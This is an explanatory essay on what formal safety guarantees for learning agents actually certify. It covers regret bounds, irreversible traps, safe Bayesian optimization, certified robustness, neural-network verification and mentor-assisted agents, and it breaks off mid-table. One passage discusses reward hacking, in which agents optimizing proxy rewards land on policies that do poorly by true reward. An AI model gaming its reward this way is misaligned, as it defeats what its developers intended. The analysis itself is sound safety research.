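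3. It picks the one that promises the highest average reward and computes a nearly optimal policy for it.
4. It follows this policy until it has taken some action in some state as often during this round as in all earlier rounds together, and then starts again.

The third step is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent gets a high reward if its optimistic guess is right and learns something if the guess is wrong.

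The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ))

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D is the diameter, the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the fastest route. It matters because a wrong action can take the agent to a bad part of the environment, and getting back may take up to D steps.

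A small problem might have 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 50, with δ set to 0.05. Regret can never exceed T because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Steps (T) | Bound on regret | Bound per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 2,200 |
| 10⁹ | 8.3 × 10¹⁰ | 83 |
| 10¹³ | 9.8 × 10¹² | 0.98 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 0.10 |

After a million steps, the bound is more than 2,000 times the largest possible regret, so it rules nothing out. It drops below that maximum only after roughly 10¹³ steps, which would take an agent making 1,000 decisions a second about 300 years.

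A loose bound does not show that the algorithm performs badly, because the theorem covers the worst environment of a given size and its proof overestimates the loss at several points. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that, for any algorithm, some environment makes the expected regret at least 0.015·√(DSAT). With the same numbers and a million steps, this is about 3,350, or a third of one per cent of the maximum. For the hardest problem of this size, the two theorems therefore rule out almost none of the possible values of regret.

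Later bounds are tighter, but often only after a very long run. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, list an algorithm from 2024 that reaches the best possible rate of regret only once T exceeds a quantity that includes the factor S⁴⁰·A²⁰. In the example, this factor alone is 10¹⁰⁰. The bound for their own algorithm replaces the diameter with the span, which is the largest difference in total reward that the choice of starting state can make and is never greater than D. If the span is 50 and the algorithm is given that value, the bound becomes informative after several million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Without that value, the figure is about 25 billion, so much of the improvement depends on knowing the span in advance.

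### What the total leaves out

When an algorithm chooses drug treatments, a few severe complications and many minor side effects can add up to the same regret (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017, *Unifying PAC and Regret*). The paper also shows that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment, as long as it does so more and more rarely.

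Some repetition of bad choices is unavoidable, because an algorithm can keep its average expected regret tending to zero only if it keeps going back to treatments that look worse. Suppose it tries one of two treatments only a limited number of times, however long it runs. If that treatment is slightly better, there is some chance that it does poorly at first and the algorithm drops it. The algorithm then loses a little on every later patient, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of patients.

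Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, called uniform-PAC. It limits how many episodes can lose more than a given amount, for every amount at once. With high probability, an algorithm with this guarantee converges to the best policy, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it automatically has a regret bound. This is an improvement for a clinic that wants severe errors to stop. But the guarantee still allows some severe errors first, and it applies to agents that start afresh in each episode.

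Very large totals can also be more likely than a small expected regret suggests. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. For algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret, the paper finds that the probability of a regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x, so a regret ten times as large is only about ten times less likely. Such large regret usually occurs when the best option happens to give poor rewards the first few times and the algorithm then rarely tries it again. Doubling the amount of exploration makes the probability fall roughly as 1/x² instead, but raises the expected regret.

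Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extended this analysis to many more kinds of reward. Some of these, including the class of all rewards confined to a fixed range, lack a property that the 1/x rule depends on, so large losses may be rarer for them. Fan and Glynn also found that if the best option's rewards vary more than the algorithm was designed for, the algorithm's expected regret can grow almost in proportion to T.

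Early behaviour is largely unconstrained too. An agent could earn nothing for its first million steps and still meet a regret bound of √T over 10¹² steps. UCRL2's theorem also sets no limit on losses in a fraction δ of runs, one in 20 in the example.

Regret also depends on a reward function that somebody had to write down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers train on a proxy, built from human ratings or automatic checks, because they cannot observe the true objective. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses three proxies that each add a bonus to a few transitions, and the policies that are optimal for them rank at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles by true reward. An agent with zero regret on any of these proxies would therefore do worse by that measure than four in five policies. The proxies were bad by design,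 so they are not evidence of how often this happens.

Even with the right reward, regret measures the distance from the best outcome, which doesn't show whether the agent did any good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest two other reference points. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is that of a course of events unrelated to what people want, as if the benefits of past human effort had disappeared. They call a performance V "η-catastrophic" if

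V ≤ V_baseline − η·(V_baseline − V_orthogonal)

In the toy example, a 48-by-48 grid on which people gradually move towards a good location, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half the benefit. No policy can exceed 10. An agent with a regret of at most 1 might therefore achieve 9, which is better than having no agent, but it might also achieve less than 7.8 if the best possible value is below about 8.8. To show that an agent helps, a regret bound must be smaller than the gap between the best possible value and the baseline. Few regret theorems mention this condition.

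### Heaven or Hell

UCRL2's bound assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. If one action permanently wrecks a robot, the expected time to return to a working state is infinite, and so are D and the bound. A tiny chance of recovery makes D finite, but if recovery takes a billion steps on average, the bound in the example stays vacuous until about 8 × 10²⁷ steps.

Bounds that use the span cover a few more environments, those in which an agent may leave some states for good, provided that every policy eventually leaves them and that all the remaining states can be reached from one another. These bounds still exclude environments with a trap that one policy enters and another avoids. UCRL2 can fail even in the environments they cover, and *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a small example in which it never converges.

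A better algorithm would not remove the difficulty. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and the agent picks the left-hand action with probability p. Its expected regret after T steps is (1 − p)·T if Heaven is on the left and p·T if Heaven is on the right. One of these is at least T/2, so no amount of computation can guarantee less regret than choosing at random, which gives T/2 in both cases. More experience doesn't help either, because the first useful observation comes after the irreversible choice.

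Adding a third action that safely gives a reward of ½ forever doesn't help. An agent that always takes it avoids Hell, but its regret is still T/2 because it never finds Heaven. Any guarantee of low regret therefore needs a further assumption. The agent might start with some knowledge of the dangers or be able to ask a mentor. The most common assumption is that every error can be repaired, which is reasonable for a board game but not for surgery.

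### Starting the count from the present

One way to avoid the assumption is to change what regret measures. At each step, the comparison is with the best that anyone could do from the state the agent is now in, however it got there. Zamir and colleagues use a version called γ-regret:

Regret_γ(T) = Σ [(1 − γ)·V\*(s_t) − r_t]

The sum runs over all T steps. V\*(s_t) is the highest expected total of future rewards from the current state s_t, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ for some γ below 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ converts this total into an average per step. Algorithms can achieve sublinear γ-regret in any finite Markov decision process, including one with traps.

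For example, an agent that enters Hell on its first step loses about a million in reward over a million steps, compared with a policy that chose Heaven. Its γ-regret is still at most 1, because V\* is 0 in Hell and no later action makes things worse. Similarly, a robot that has driven off a cliff counts as behaving optimally if it does the best it can from the bottom.

A bound on γ-regret is still useful when every error can be repaired, because it leads to a bound on ordinary regret. Zamir and colleagues obtained their bound this way. But when some errors can't be repaired, γ-regret can be low even when the result is one that a safety guarantee is supposed to exclude. Jaksch and colleagues had noted a milder problem with this kind of comparison: an agent that considers only its next reward can have zero regret without ever moving to the states where the rewards are better.

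### Agents that must try everything

A related guarantee sets no limit on total loss and requires only that the agent eventually behave well. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from wherever it has ended up. This is weaker than requiring no regret against the best policy from the start, since falling into a trap doesn't violate it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this weaker requirement is dangerous.

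The argument considers a plan of action, such as jumping off a high roof to see whether one can fly, and an agent that carries it out five times and never again. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the agent carries out the plan a sixth time, after which every reward is the maximum forever. A computer could simulate this environment, so the agent has to become optimal there too. But its experience would be the same in both environments, so it would never make the sixth attempt and would miss the maximum rewards. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in both must therefore try again. The same reasoning applies to any computable plan, after any number of attempts.

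So the agent tries every plan infinitely often, provided the opportunity keeps arising. If a plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and tends to zero as the attempts continue. The theorem's conclusion is that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated. Incapacitated here means that the agent no longer has any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself.

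The proof assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that already had them would have no reason to explore further. Cohen and colleagues add that all existing asymptotically optimal agents behave this way even without that assumption. Being "incapacitated" in this sense isn't always a handicap. A chess program can't destroy itself and is no worse for it, but a robot or person that had lost every means of self-destruction would have lost many other abilities too.

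The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. It does not cover an agent that can rule out some environments beforehand or that accepts missing some opportunities. Cohen and colleagues relate that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let a person fly, but did not test it. Most people would call that sensible, although it rules out asymptotic optimality. The result is therefore a strong reason not to ask for this guarantee, but it does not show that every capable learner will destroy itself.

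### Optimal according to a prior

A Bayesian agent can decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk. It starts with a prior, which gives each possible environment a probability. It updates these probabilities as it observes more, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is an idealized agent of this kind whose prior includes every computable environment. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring altogether, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given their theorem.

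Whether AIXI settles on a good policy depends on its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy, however poor. It assigns high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no reward forever after it deviates. Following the policy never produces evidence against this possibility, so the agent never stops believing it.

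In one version, the agent believes there is a 91 per cent chance that deviating from its policy leads to Hell, where the reward is always 0. Deviating is then worth at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent sticks to its policy as long as it expects to score more than 0.1 that way. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the policy gets only every third one right, the agent scores 1/3 indefinitely. Tossing a coin would average 1/2, but the agent is still optimal by its own prior.

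Nobody would deliberately choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. As an exception, they note that a Bayesian agent does eventually become optimal if every state stays within reach and the agent looks further and further ahead.

Another standard, Pareto optimality, doesn't depend on a prior. It requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets this standard over the class of all computable environments, because for any rival policy, some environment rewards the original and punishes the rival at the point where they first differ. Averaging a policy's reward over all environments separates good policies from bad, but the average needs a prior to weight the environments. Under some priors, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any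 policy can.

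## What do guarantees based on smoothness certify?

An agent facing Heaven or Hell learns nothing about an action until it has taken it. Many real choices are less isolated. If a robot arm moves safely at one speed, it will probably also move safely at a slightly higher one, so the agent can approach danger in small steps. Researchers call the assumption that similar situations have similar outcomes smoothness. (Theorems about agents that ask a mentor for help need something like it, so that advice given in one situation carries over to similar ones.)

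A guarantee also needs a number for how quickly outcomes can change. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for any two points x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between them. Suppose that f measures safety and that a point is safe if its value is at least h. If f(x) is above h by a margin m, then f cannot fall below h anywhere within a distance m/L of x. With a margin of 1 and L = 2, one safe observation certifies every point within 0.5.

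If the true L is 4, the value may have fallen to h at a distance of 0.25, and at 0.5 it may be 1 below h. The proof therefore doesn't justify the agent's certification of points beyond 0.25, though some of them may be safe. These points make up three quarters of the certified region in two dimensions and 99.9 per cent in ten.

Data can show that an assumed L is too small. For example, if two observations 0.1 apart differ in value by 0.3, L must be at least 3. But no finite set of observations can show that L is large enough, because the function might change faster between them. Suppose an agent measures f at intervals of 0.1 and finds it 1 above h every time. All the measured slopes are zero. Yet if the true L is 40, f could drop by 2 halfway between two measurements, which would put it 1 below h. Taking measurements closer together shrinks the gaps but doesn't remove them. If the agent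 must avoid all errors, it also has to know that each measurement is safe before making it.

*Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA memorandum (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), lists among the common assumptions of machine learning that similar inputs have similar outputs. It notes that this is often but not always true and is difficult to verify statistically. It treats smoothness separately, in the mathematical sense of having derivatives of every order. Smoothness in this sense doesn't by itself provide a usable L. For example, sin(1000x) is smooth, but its slope reaches 1,000.

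Sometimes no L exists, for example when the height of the ground under a robot changes abruptly at the edge of a cliff. The choice of distance measure matters too, since two shell commands can differ by a single space when one deletes a temporary folder and the other deletes a whole disk. The smoothness assumption is much more plausible for speeds and temperatures than for text.

### SafeOpt step by step

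*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for the best setting of a system, such as a robot's controller, while avoiding every setting with a value below h. The user supplies L and at least one setting known to be safe. Researchers have since applied SafeOpt and its variants to robots and to deep brain stimulation.

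Because measurements are noisy, SafeOpt works with estimates. It uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that fits a curve to the measurements and gives every point x an estimated value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). Each round has four steps:

1. SafeOpt computes the interval μ(x) ± β·σ(x) for every point, and keeps only the part that lies within all earlier intervals for that point. The ends of what remains are the lower bound ℓ(x) and the upper bound u(x).
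2. It expands the safe set by adding every point x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. This is the m/L rule again, with the lowest plausible value in place of the true one.
3. Within the safe set, it selects the points that might be the best and those that might allow further expansion if their values turn out to be high.
4. It measures whichever of these has the widest interval, and updates its estimates.

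The theorem guarantees that, with a probability chosen beforehand, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and converges to the best setting it can reach safely. It may never reach a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe region. Unlike a regret bound, this guarantee covers every step, so it can rule out irreversible errors.

The proof requires the intervals to contain the true function everywhere and in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. This depends on β, for which a modern version of the theorem allows

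β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2·ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here R limits the noise, λ is a noise setting in the regression, I is the identity matrix, and K is a matrix showing how closely related the measured points are. B is an upper bound on the norm of f. The norm is a number that reflects how large f is and how rapidly it varies.

The norm can be understood by treating f as a sum of bumps that have the same shape but different heights. The shape comes from the kernel, the formula the regression uses for how closely two points are related. If f consists of two bumps of heights 3 and 4 that don't overlap, its norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A tall, narrow bump in an unmeasured region raises the norm without affecting the data.

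### Guessing the norm

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that users have no way to obtain B in practice. Mathematicians can describe the norm in many ways, for example as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid variation, but none of these descriptions lets engineers calculate B from what they know about a machine. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, all implementations of SafeOpt and its variants had instead used heuristics, typically a fixed β of 2, 3 or 4, which the theorem doesn't cover.

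To test whether this matters, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. Where the algorithm computed β, they set δ to 0.01. LoSBO, in the last row, is their own alternative.

| Version | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
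| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With δ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the chance of an unsafe run is at most 1 per cent for each function. With B = 2.5, fewer than 1 per cent of all runs were unsafe, but on the worst function the figure was over 13 per cent. A user has only one function and can't tell whether it is one with a high rate of unsafe runs.

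A very large B is safe but often useless. When B was twice the true norm, the algorithm failed to get started in two thirds of runs, so users have a reason to guess low. It is also unclear what a cautious guess would be, because people lack the intuition for the size of this norm that they have for a slope.

A follow-up on control systems, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice if their safety relies on this bound. This conclusion is not about how often the algorithms fail, and Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that people have used SafeOpt successfully with a fixed β.

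LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. After measuring a value y at x, it adds to the safe set every point x′ that satisfies

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line: the true value at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) on the way to x′. If y is 1 above h, E is 0.1 and L is 2, the certified radius is 0.45. The Gaussian process still chooses where to measure next, but errors in it can only make the search less efficient. The guarantee also holds with certainty instead of high probability.

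LoSBO had no unsafe runs and the best final performance, but Fiedler and colleagues set L by computing each function's steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent, which no real user could do. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when L is wrong. LoSBO also requires a hard limit on the noise, which Gaussian noise doesn't have, and it lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting. These drawbacks are reasonable because LoSBO removes an assumption that users can't check. It still needs L, as SafeOpt did, but an engineer can sometimes justify L from the physics of the machine.

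### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers have tried to keep the norm bound but estimate it during the search. *PACSBO* (2024) proposed an algorithm that needs no norm bound in advance, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) proved safety for an algorithm of this kind. The 2025 algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise, calculates their norms, and takes one of the largest as B. A neural network also estimates the norm and can raise B further, but the proof doesn't depend on the network.

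The theorem states that, with confidence at least 1 − κ, B is large enough with probability at least 1 − γ, provided that the number of random functions, m, satisfies

(1 − γ)^(m−1)·(1 + γ(m − 1)) ≤ κ

With 100 random functions and γ = 0.05, the left side is about 0.037, so κ can be 0.04. This guarantee relies on a new assumption, that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Because it needs this assumption as well as data, it doesn't contradict the argument about gaps between measurements. The algorithm's designers choose the distribution when they decide how many bumps a random function has and how tall they can be. A real system with a sharper drop than their random functions usually have would break the assumption, and the measurements might not reveal it.

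Tokmak and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, and reported better safety and performance than SafeOpt achieved with a randomly guessed norm. These results are useful evidence that the random functions resemble those systems, but someone still has to judge whether they resemble a new system.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, instead use the fact that the smoothest function through a finite set of measurements never has a larger norm than the true function. As the measurements become denser, its norm rises towards the true norm. They prove how fast the remaining gap shrinks when the true function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. Their first method fits a curve to the rising norms and extrapolates it to infinitely dense measurements, and their second estimates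 an upper bound on the true norm.

In tests on functions with known norms, both methods gave estimates very close to the true values. Wenzel and colleagues report that the second method always gave a valid upper bound, but their table of results contains an exception. For sin(2πx) with the roughest kernel, the estimated bound is 4.49873 and the true norm is 4.49880. A small safety factor would cover the shortfall, but it shows that the estimate isn't a proved bound. Wenzel and colleagues accept that their methods are partly heuristic when the number of measurements is finite, although the underlying theory is exact.

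The methods also need noise-free measurements on a dense grid, with up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, and they assume that measuring is safe everywhere. These requirements suit the main example, in which a fast approximation replaces a slow controller for a chemical reactor, because each measurement is just a calculation by the slow controller. A robot learning to walk can't test thousands of settings, including the ones that make it fall, to find out which are safe.

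### Certified robustness of classifiers

Image classifiers often violate smoothness badly. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, shows an example in which changing one pixel made a neural network classify a red traffic light as green. A classifier is locally robust at an input x if it gives every input in a given region around x the same label as x. A certificate of robustness proves this for one x and one region.

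Randomized smoothing obtains such proofs by making a classifier smooth, so nobody has to guess L. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

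where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16.

This is the m/L rule again. With two labels, the formula simplifies to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Averaging over the noise keeps Φ⁻¹(p_A) from changing faster than 1/σ per unit of distance, so L is 1/σ, which is 2 in the example. The margin m is Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is 2.33, and dividing it by 2 gives R = 1.16.

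The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values in the image, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers any change to a single colour value. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical test image, each can change by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness. Shifting or rotating the picture slightly can easily exceed the radius, although people would hardly notice. Kwiatkowska calls for methods based on what a change means rather than on pixels.

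Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so users estimate it by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all receive the same label, p_A is at least 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, not certainty. Certifying a larger radius requires more samples or more noise.

A certificate shows that the classifier's label stays the same within the certified radius, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. A classifier that calls every image a cat has p_A = 1 everywhere and an infinite certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts an image only if its label is both correct and certified at a given radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter achieved 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other 51 per cent were misclassified or not certified at that radius. Measuring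 certified accuracy requires known labels, so for a new, unlabelled photograph the certificate alone can't show whether the classifier is right.

### Rounding errors

These certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found cases where rounding had made the certificate wrong and inputs inside the certified radius received a different label. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) gives a simple classifier for which randomized smoothing produces false certificates.

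Ordinary images are unlikely to cause such failures, but they matter because a certificate is meant to rule out failures even on inputs chosen to cause them. Both papers propose repairs. Jin and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounded outwards so that the true value always lies between them. The certificate then relies on the worse limit. The other paper changes randomized smoothing so that its certificates remain valid with rounded numbers. Like the corrected proof of binary search, both repairs include the computer's actual arithmetic in the model.

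### How large a network can tools verify?

Randomized smoothing only requires running a network many times, so it works on large networks. Verification tools instead calculate bounds on what each layer can output for all inputs in a region. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the tools split the problem into smaller cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, scored high enough overall that it must have solved some of the VGG16 problems, although solving a problem can mean finding a counterexample instead of a proof. Most of the networks were far smaller:

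| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million |
| Classifiers for small colour images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 |

The transformers matter most for current AI because large language models have the same basic design. Designers limited the competition's transformers to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. Large language models often have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a million times as many as the competition's transformers.

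In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That success rate is high, but people chose most of the problems because tools had some chance of solving them. Kaulen also ran the tool on 60,000 robustness problems for six classifiers trained to be easy to certify, and about 5 per cent remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. Such training reduces accuracy. One classifier for small colour images labelled only 57 per cent of them correctly, and it was both correct and certified against changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 on 35 per cent.

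The tools make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer and an early prototype had 955. When tools disagree, the organizers check the proposed counterexample by running the network on it. This check misses the error if every tool wrongly accepts a property, so the competition includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

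Vibecheck took second place. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems and gave no incorrect answers. AI can evidently help people write verifiers faster, but large networks are still difficult to verify.

Rounding causes trouble here too, because many of the tools' methods assume exact arithmetic. The organizers now accept a counterexample as proof that another tool is wrong only if running the network on it shows an exact violation of the stated property. Ladner and colleagues note that the verdict on borderline cases can still depend on the software and hardware used to run the network.

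The control problems come closest to guarantees for agents. In one set, the tools must prove that a safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits, not just near chosen examples. Those systems have only two to six state variables, and the proof includes a mathematical description of how each system moves. The networks have also finished learning. As van Wesel and Goodloe point out, further learning invalidates the verification, so an agent that keeps learning needs either a new proof after every update or a monitor that checks its actions as it runs.

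## What does access to a mentor guarantee?

SafeOpt learns about unfamiliar settings by trying ones slightly beyond those it already treats as safe. An agent with a mentor can ask what to do before trying anything unfamiliar, and a mentor who knows the way to Heaven solves the Heaven or Hell problem at the first step. But an agent would be of little use if its mentor had to answer every question, so it should also need less help over time. Benjamin Plaut, Stuart Russell and their co-authors have studied when an agent can be both safe and increasingly independent.

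They use "catastrophe" for any irreversible error, such as a car crash or a serious medical mistake. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s. The probability of getting through T steps safely is then the product

μ(s₁, a₁) × μ(s₂, a₂) × … × μ(s_T, a_T)

Small risks compound over many steps, so a good average is not enough. The aim is for the gap between the mentor's product and the agent's to shrink to zero as T grows.

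### Why asking is not enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first proved that if an agent's requests for help become rare, there is some environment where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. This holds even if the agent knows in advance every state it will meet.

The proof uses an environment with many small, unrelated dangers. Suppose that each state is a random number between 0 and 1, that this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and that the agent has two actions. In each section, one action is safe everywhere. The other is safe at the edges but becomes riskier towards the middle, where its probability of causing a catastrophe reaches 1 in 20,000. Which action is safe varies from section to section without any pattern.

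Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and about half its guesses are wrong. It therefore takes the risky action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time, which leaves it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor is certain to avoid it.

The proof uses more sections than the agent has requests, but fewer than it has steps. The number can't be too large, because each risk shrinks as sections are added. With a million sections, an agent that guessed everywhere would still survive with a probability of about 88 per cent.

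The agent fails here because there is no pattern to learn. To exclude such cases, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of states for which the class contains a policy matching every possible assignment of two actions. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than x metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for a distant obstacle but not for a closer one. The class of policies in the counterexample has a VC dimension of 10,000, which grows without limit as the number of sections rises.

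### Local generalization

The agent also needs a reason to believe that advice given in one state applies in another. Plaut and his co-authors call their assumption local generalization. If π(s) is the mentor's action in state s, then for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. Both terms on the left concern what happens in s. One is the probability of avoiding catastrophe with the mentor's advice for s, and the other is the probability with the advice for s′. If L is 0.5 and the states are 0.01 apart, using the old advice adds at most 0.005 to the risk.

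Local generalization is a little weaker than the smoothness SafeOpt requires. It allows danger to rise steeply from one state to the next, provided that the mentor's advice for one still works in the other. If the mentor is optimal, ordinary Lipschitz continuity implies local generalization.

Plaut and colleagues consider two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which would usually carry almost the same cancer risk. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, they argue, a good description of the images would place the two spots far apart. This defence of the assumption still depends on somebody or something getting the description right.

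The agent doesn't need to know L, which is an advantage over SafeOpt. But L is a factor in the final bound, so a user who doesn't know L can't work out how much risk the theorem allows.

### The 2025 algorithm

The algorithm combines a default learner with a check for unfamiliar states. The default learner has a list of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor so far. At each step:

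1. The agent observes the state, and the default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored requests for the most similar state in which the mentor recommended that same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor, follows the advice and stores it.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. At random, with probability k/T, it also asks the mentor in order to update the weights of the candidate policies.

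The proof bounds the added risk by multiplying the maximum number of mistakes the default learner makes by L·ε, the most risk each mistake can add. The L·ε limit holds because the mentor recommended the same action in a state no more than ε away. A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but requires more requests to the mentor.

Plaut and colleagues prove their main theorem with three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. They start with a learner that is told the correct action after every step and can't make irreversible errors, a problem for which good algorithms already exist. If the learner hears the correct action only when it asks, it can ask at random steps and run an existing algorithm only on those, which multiplies the bound on its mistakes by T/k. Adding the check for unfamiliar states turns this learner into one that avoids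 catastrophe.

The last reduction concerns reward in a Markov decision process with traps. An agent can earn less than its mentor by choosing worse actions or by ending up in worse states. Local generalization, applied to the transition probabilities, limits how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's. After one mistake, the agent may lose the reward from every remaining step, so the regret can be about T times the bound on catastrophe. This regret is still sublinear in T because the bound on catastrophe tends to zero.

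The result is Theorem 10. Both the regret and the number of requests grow at most in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the dimension of the state space, the number of quantities needed to describe a state. Since the exponent is below 1, the average regret and the rate of asking both tend to zero. The comparison is with the mentor's whole run from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of almost T. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first no-regret guarantee for environments with traps and infinitely many states.

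### What the bound allows in a million steps

With T = 10⁶, and leaving out constants and other factors, the formulas give these values:

| Dimension (n) | Distance that counts as familiar (ε) | Requests | Factor in the catastrophe bound |
|---|---|---|---|
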